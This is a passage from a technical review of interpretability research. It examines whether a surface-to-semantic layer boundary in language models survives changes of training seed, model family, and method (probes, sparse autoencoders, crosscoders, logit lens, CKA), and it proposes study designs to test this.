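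The checkpoints provide more useful evidence, showing that BERT held most of its information about parts of speech long before the pipeline order had fully developed. Probes for part of speech reached over 90% of their final score within about the first 10,000 of 2 million training steps, when the tasks still largely shared the same layers. The tasks continued to separate until about step 500,000, with topic moving to lower layers and sentiment and inference moving to higher ones. Sentiment and inference improved again late in training, so the separation may help with harder tasks, but Müller-Eberstein and colleagues didn't intervene to test this.

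*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the best resource for comparing training seeds in models that predict the next token. It provides ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Each seed changes both the initial weights and how the training text is divided into batches. Probes for seven linguistic tasks improved at similar points in training across seeds. But each probe combined all the layers, and the published results give no depth profile, so they don't show in which layers the information appears.

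*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) looked for attention heads that help to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word in nine seeds of Pythia-14M, a six-layer model. Such a head might attend from "lamb" to the clue "marinated" in "marinated lamb". The head that attended most strongly to the clue was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. In every seed, the largest change in attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

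Trott found the same pattern for heads that attend to the previous token. They emerged at about the same time in four sizes of Pythia, but in Pythia-14M they appeared in either layer 3 or layer 4. The two findings aren't independent, because in "marinated lamb" the clue is also the previous token.

Two attention heads that behave alike on one kind of sentence can behave differently on another. When Rivière and Trott inserted words between the clue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in the original Pythia-14M still attended to "friendly", while the other mostly attended to "of". Without these longer sentences, a researcher might have concluded that both heads specialise in word meaning. Disabling these heads harmed the model's ability to distinguish meanings more than disabling other heads in the same layer. However, Rivière and Trott disabled heads only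 in the original model, so we don't know whether the heads in layer 4 of other seeds have the same role.

These results show that a function can move by one layer out of six, or 17% of the depth, between otherwise similar copies of a model, although a single head is not a stage.

Few studies directly test whether stage boundaries stay in place across training seeds. Lad and colleagues compared models of different sizes and families rather than several runs of one model. Tao and colleagues used six runs of Pythia-160M, but measured the effects of bypassing layers and did not look for a boundary. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale structure in small models trained from four seeds, but its "stage boundaries" are points in training rather than depths in the network.

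### Differences between model families

Models from different families can differ in more than the position of the boundary. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) probed two models with about a billion parameters each. In Llama-3.2-1B, probe accuracy rose sharply through the early and middle layers and then levelled off. In Gemma-3-1B, it was highest at the input and fell steadily to chance by the last layer.

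The opposite trends are evidence against a depth profile that all language models share. They are weaker evidence that Gemma lacks a stage that Llama has, because the information may only have changed format.

BERT's relatives also differ in where they encode linguistic knowledge, according to *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021). One possible reason is the training objective. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) followed nine levels of linguistic structure through the layers of models trained on recorded speech. When the objective required a model to predict higher-level targets, several of these levels ended up together in its upper layers. The order in which levels appear across layers may thus partly reflect what a model has to predict, rather than a sequence of steps that language processing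 requires.

### How to separate seeds, inputs and families

A comparison that changes several things at once can't show which of them moved the boundary. Suppose a study finds boundaries after these layers (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Ordinary text | Program code |
|---|---|---|
| Family 1, seed 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Family 1, seed 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Family 2, seed 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Family 2, seed 2 | 5 | 7 |

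Changing the input moves the boundary by two layers, changing the seed moves it by one, and changing the model family has no effect. A researcher who tested only the first model on text and the last model on code would see a three-layer difference and might wrongly attribute it to the family.

A minimal study should therefore run the same texts through every copy of every model, with several copies of each model trained from different seeds. Pythia-160M and the smallest GPT-2 would suit this, because both have 12 layers and researchers have already trained several copies of each. Two families are enough to show that a boundary can differ between families, but not to estimate how much it usually differs. Adding more families would help only partly because, as Trott points out, the models that exist are not a representative sample of those that could exist.

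Five seeds per family is a reasonable minimum. If the boundary falls at layer 3 in half of all seeds and at layer 4 in the other half, three seeds will all have the same boundary 25% of the time, but five will only about 6% of the time. Two of the ten Pythia-410M runs had sudden jumps in loss and performed worse than the others. Unstable runs like these need separate treatment, because including them could make ordinary seeds look more variable than they are.

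The study should locate the boundary separately for each text, and for each token where possible. It should also train every probe several times on the same model. Otherwise, noise of the kind Niu and colleagues found could be mistaken for a difference between models trained with different seeds.

The final step is an intervention that uses the differences between seeds. The researcher finds each copy's boundary with one set of texts, then swaps neighbouring layers while running another set. Suppose the boundary comes after layer 3 in one copy and after layer 4 in another. If it separates two stages, swapping layers 3 and 4 should do unusual damage in the first copy, and swapping layers 4 and 5 should do so in the second. If swapping the same pair of layers does the most damage in both copies, the measured boundary probably isn't why the order of the layers matters.

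## Does the boundary survive a change of measuring method?

A measuring method that misplaces a boundary may do so in every seed and every model. Researchers can find such an error only by changing the method. The surface-to-semantic transition is a good test case because measuring it with sparse autoencoders requires many choices, and recent studies show how much several of them matter.

### From activations to a depth profile

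A typical SAE study has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record the residual stream after each chosen layer.
2. Train a separate SAE on each layer's recordings.
3. Show a language model the texts that activate each latent most strongly, and have it write a label, such as "words that start with 'br'" or "expressions of doubt".
4. Sort the labels into surface and semantic, and plot the surface share at each layer.

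In step 2, the SAE turns a state h into latent activations z, and then turns z into a reconstruction ĥ:

z = f(W·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + c

The function f sets most entries of z to zero. In the common TopK type, f keeps only the k largest entries. Each column of D is one latent's direction in the residual stream. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to bring ĥ close to h.

Researchers usually check the labels as well. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, gave a language model each label with five texts that activated the latent and five that didn't. They kept a label only if the model identified all five activating texts and wrongly picked at most one of the others.

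*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports labels for English latents in Llama 3.2 1B. Labels at layers 0 and 2 mostly concerned punctuation, function words and parts of words. Those at layers 4 and 8 concerned longer phrases and clauses, and those at layer 15 concerned style and discourse structure. This looks like a surface-to-semantic transition, but the last two measurements are seven layers apart, so they can't show how sharp the change is.

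### What counts as a surface latent

The result of step 4 depends on how the researcher separates surface-level latents from semantic ones. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) classifies a latent using ten texts that strongly activate it. The latent is surface-level if one rule about form explains at least eight of the texts. It is semantic if a single concept is the best explanation for at least six and no surface rule is enough. Fixed phrases, names and local syntax all count as surface. Other researchers contrast surface form with phrases and syntactic roles, so they don't count syntax as surface. Two studies could therefore place the boundary at different depths even if they used the same latents.

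Near the output, a "surface" feature can also concern the spelling of the next token rather than the current one. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found 114 latents in a model's final layer that raise or lower the scores of many tokens with the same first letter. Counting these together with latents for the current token's spelling could make the model seem to return to its input's surface form when it is actually preparing its output.

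Labels can be wrong too, and more often at some depths than at others. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Karne selected latents that had semantic labels and were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These latents missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in a reworded English sentence. They also missed it up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script, although the two versions differ only in their letters. The gap between Serbian and English grew with depth. A count of semantic labels may therefore overstate how general the latents are, especially in later layers.

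### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Even with perfect labels, training the SAE again can produce different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by input weights and matching by output direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

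In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared between training runs with different random seeds. In a dictionary of about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in only one dictionary. Many of these had accurate labels, so an accurate label doesn't show that a latent will reappear with a different seed.

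The overlap was lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle, which is the more important finding for a depth profile. This variation matters because the latents that fail to reappear differ from the rest in other ways too.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels of unstable latents and 11.3% of the labels of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of unstable latents' labels and 32.0% of stable latents' labels.

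A change in the mix of stable and unstable latents can therefore look like a change in the model. In this invented example, one-third of stable latents and 70% of unstable latents are surface-level at both layers:

| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable latents | 300 (100 surface) | 600 (200 surface) |
| Unstable latents | 700 (490 surface) | 400 (280 surface) |
| Surface share of all 1,000 | 59% | 48% |

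The surface share falls by 11 points, although neither group has changed. Weighting each latent by how often it is active doesn't solve the problem, since the share still falls from 51% to 41% with the frequencies from GPT-2. Reporting the surface share separately for stable latents does solve it, since that share is 33% at both layers here.

The measured effect in GPT-2 is probably smaller. Between layers 4 and 10, the share of unstable latents fell from 21.9% to 3.1%, and the share of stable latents rose from 33.9% to 48.4%. If each group had the same label frequencies at both layers as at layer 7, and latents of intermediate stability had frequencies between those of the two groups, this shift alone would lower the share of labels containing the word "substring" by 4 or 5 percentage points. A much larger drop would need another explanation.

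Dictionary size can change the shape of the whole profile. This table shows the share of unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in Pythia-160M:

| Latents in dictionary | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 13.6% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| 32,768 | 10.9% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 65,536 | 4.9% | 46.8% | 11.4% |

If unstable latents in Pythia encode surface features as often as those in GPT-2, the surface share would fall slightly with depth in the smallest dictionary but peak at layer 7 in the largest. The unstable share also depends on sparsity. At layer 7 of GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 80 increased it from 5.3% to 11.8%. An older type of SAE, which penalises large activations instead of fixing the number of active latents, had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

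However, unstable latents as a group occupy nearly the same region of the residual stream in every run, even though their individual directions differ, so they are not just noise. Many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and SAEs may similarly learn different directions for the same region. To test this idea, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known directions and crowded 20 of them into a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the crowded 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Measuring how much of the residual stream lies in the region may therefore be more reliable than counting the latents in it.

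### A baseline with random weights

A measurement that gives the same result for a trained network and one with random weights doesn't show what training produced, because the random network has learned nothing about language. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on both kinds of network, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model labelled 100 latents per SAE, then used each label to predict which tokens activated the latent.

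In many cases, especially in the larger models, the labels worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They worked no better than chance when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Text has regularities, such as recurring words, and a random network can preserve them well enough for an SAE to find them.

Other measurements did distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their study on a random GPT-2, the labels could still score well, but the stable share fell sharply. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, which is 0 bits for a latent that responds only to "bank" and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight tokens. This entropy increased with depth in trained models but not in random ones. Training must therefore produce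 the trend, though not necessarily through stages. Latents would also become less specific to single tokens with depth if every layer added a little context to each token. Unstable latents respond to fewer tokens and their share falls with depth, which may also explain some of the increase.

Many latents in later layers still respond to single tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of the latents at layer 8 of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, could each be activated by a single token.

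Karne also made a depth profile without labels by comparing which latents two texts activate. The score is the number of latents active for both texts divided by the number active for either. If each text activates 15 latents and they share 10, the score is 10/20, or 0.5. Karne compared 300 English sentences with Russian paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the language, alphabet and wording.

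The score averaged 0.39 across the 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. It dropped briefly at first, rose to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, and then declined. The result held when Karne changed the dictionary size and sparsity, and the overall pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B.

This is the best SAE evidence that representations come to depend less on surface form, because it doesn't rely on labels and holds when the dictionary changes. But the profile rises and then falls gradually across layers, with no abrupt change. Any semantic stage would therefore need a second boundary, where the shared meaning starts to give way to something else, perhaps preparation for the next word in a particular language.

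The answer also depends on which latents a researcher compares. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small study of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B, compared texts that expressed the same topics in different forms, such as symbols and prose. The latents most specific to one kind of text rarely overlapped between forms, which suggests surface representations. But in the same dictionaries, the complete sets of activations were more similar within a topic than between topics. This grouping by topic appeared at every layer tested in GPT-2, but only at the last one tested in Gemma. A researcher could therefore classify the same layer as surface-level by counting specialised latents, or as semantic by comparing all its latents.

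### Following latents across layers

These problems arise partly because each layer has its own dictionary, with no fixed correspondence between the latents of one layer and those of the next. Researchers can avoid comparing separate counts by linking latents in neighbouring layers or by training one dictionary for several layers at once.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, linked existing dictionaries for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they looked for the most similar direction in each of three places: the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's attention output and its MLP output. They then checked which of these three predecessors were active on the same token as the latent. If only the residual stream predecessor was active, the latent had probably persisted from the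 previous layer. If only the MLP predecessor was active, the MLP had probably introduced the latent.

The origins of latents were most uncertain in layers 0 to 5, fairly steady in layers 6 to 15, and increasingly traceable to the previous layer from layer 16 on. Fewer new latents appeared after layer 18. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Lerner, Balcells and colleagues) also found many latents that pass from one layer to the next, some that combine earlier latents, and some that become more specialised.

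Paulo and Belrose pointed out that the dictionaries for Gemma 2 all started from the same random seed, so some latents may match because they started with the same weights. Laptev and colleagues partly answered this with an intervention. Removing the best-matching predecessor switched off the later latent more often than removing one chosen at random from the five best matches, so the links carry some causal information.

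A missing match is also ambiguous. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents with a match in the next layer were mostly stable, so an unstable dictionary can make latents seem new. In Gemma 2 2B, only 4.2% of latents were unstable at layer 7 and 0.5% at layer 18, but they didn't measure the first few layers, where the uncertainty was greatest.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided matching by training one SAE on the residual streams of all layers. Over many tokens, a typical latent was active at many layers, but for any one token it was usually active at only one. The variance in depth for a single latent and token was only about 1% to 10% of that latent's variance over all tokens. The researchers had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream preserves what earlier layers write.

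The same latent appears at different depths for different tokens, which is strong evidence against reading a layer's average as a description of every token. It is weaker evidence that the information itself comes and goes, because the SAE rescales each state and keeps only the largest activations. Suppose a residual stream starts with one unit of spelling, and each layer adds one unit in a new perpendicular direction. After rescaling to unit length, the spelling component is 1/√4, or 0.5, after layer 3 and 1/√16, or 0.25, after layer 15. Once enough larger components have been added, the spelling latent is no longer among the largest activations and the SAE drops it, even though no layer has erased the spelling information.

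A crosscoder encodes a token's states at all layers together into one set of latents, then reconstructs each layer using a separate set of output directions. As Barez and colleagues explain, one latent can therefore capture a pattern that persists through several layers or changes between them. The length of the latent's output direction at each layer gives its depth profile.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that these profiles can be misleading. For each latent, they calculated

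coherence = (sum of the layers' contributions) / (largest single contribution)

With eight layers, this is 1 if only one layer contributes and 8 if all contribute equally. When they measured contributions by the lengths of the output directions, the average was above 7. When they instead blanked out one layer's input at a time and measured how much the latent's activation changed, the average was only about 2. So latents that seemed to persist through almost all the layers depended mainly on one or two.

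They designed a new crosscoder that roughly doubled this second figure, partly by hiding random layers during training. Its latents that used many layers tended to detect concepts, such as US states, while those that used few tended to detect digits or punctuation. But hiding layers favors latents that use several, so some of the persistence comes from the training method.

Two other designs favour information that affects the prediction, so they could miss a surface property that the model uses early and then discards. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains its dictionary, for each token, only on the layer whose state matters most for predicting the next token. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) starts from the output and trains each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer.

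Together, these methods provide good evidence that representations both persist and change with depth, but they don't agree on a boundary. They also can't rule out drift, because accumulated small updates would also keep some latents active while others become too weak to detect.

### What other methods would register under drift

Other tools don't depend on a dictionary, but they too can produce apparent boundaries when the layers all do the same kind of work:

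| Method | Likely result under drift |
|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | An S-shaped rise, earlier for easier properties |
| Logit lens | A sudden change in the top token when one score overtakes another |
| CKA | Low similarity among early layers and high similarity among late ones |
| Surface share of SAE latents | A gradual fall as context accumulates |

*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) used the logit lens to measure how often each layer's state decoded to the current token and how often to the next one. In Gemma 2 2B, the shift from the current token to the next came around layer 17. Drift could produce the same result if the next token's score rose steadily until it overtook the current token's. The shift is also not surface-to-semantic, because it is from one token to another.

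If the residual stream starts empty and every layer adds an equally strong, unrelated arrangement of the inputs, the CKA between layer l and a later layer m is √(l/m). For neighbouring layers, this value rises with depth along the same curve as cosine similarity does when updates are equal in size. A CKA map of all layer pairs would show a large block of similar late layers with a soft edge, even without the distortion that a few dominant inputs cause.

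Sawmya and colleagues got different results from two methods on Pythia-12B. A map of cosines between layers has three blocks: layers 1 to 3, layers 4 to 35 and layer 36. They also applied dictionaries trained on single layers to the rest of the model. The dictionaries from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near their own depth, while the activity of the early dictionaries fell and then partly recovered near the output. The map suggests one long middle stage, but the dictionaries suggest continual change within it. Both could be right, because cosines mostly reflect what the layers have in common, and a dictionary trained on one layer fits that layer best.

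### When agreement counts

Agreement between methods is informative only if the methods wouldn't all make the same mistake. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found similar trends across layers in the length of the residual stream vectors and in the activation of latents related to reasoning. Both measurements use the same vectors, and a longer vector tends to activate latents more strongly unless the researcher corrects for its length, so their agreement is weak evidence for a boundary.

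In Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens output changes around layer 17, and Laptev and colleagues saw fewer new latents after layer 18. These methods have less in common, so the match is more interesting. But Laptev and colleagues described changes near layers 5, 15 and 18, so a boundary placed at random would fall within one layer of one of them about a third of the time.

Agreement among tools that only record the residual stream can help rule out noise, but not drift that would affect them all. Suppose a probe, the logit lens and an SAE all place a boundary near layer 11. If a stage would produce this agreement 80% of the time and drift 60% of the time, the agreement raises the odds of a stage over drift by a factor of only 1.3. Suppose swapping layers around layer 11 also does unusual damage, which a stage would cause 80% of the time but drift only 10%. That result raises the odds by a factor of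 8.

The most informative combination of methods is an intervention and a measurement of each layer's update rather than of the residual stream, provided that no single cause could explain both results. The evidence for the boundary at layer 6 of Qwen3-8B may not meet that condition, because a massive activation might explain both the similarity map and the damage from skipping layers.

Different measures of the same intervention can also rank early and late layers differently. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) ablated latents that respond to a single token. Late ablations lowered that token's score 13 to 30 times as much as early ones, but early ablations caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed. Part of this reversal is probably due to the number of layers left to disrupt. In a 26-layer model, 24 layers follow layer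 2 but only 6 follow layer 20, so even equal disruption per layer would give the early ablation four times the total. Comparing the average disruption per remaining layer would show how much of the difference comes from what the latents do.
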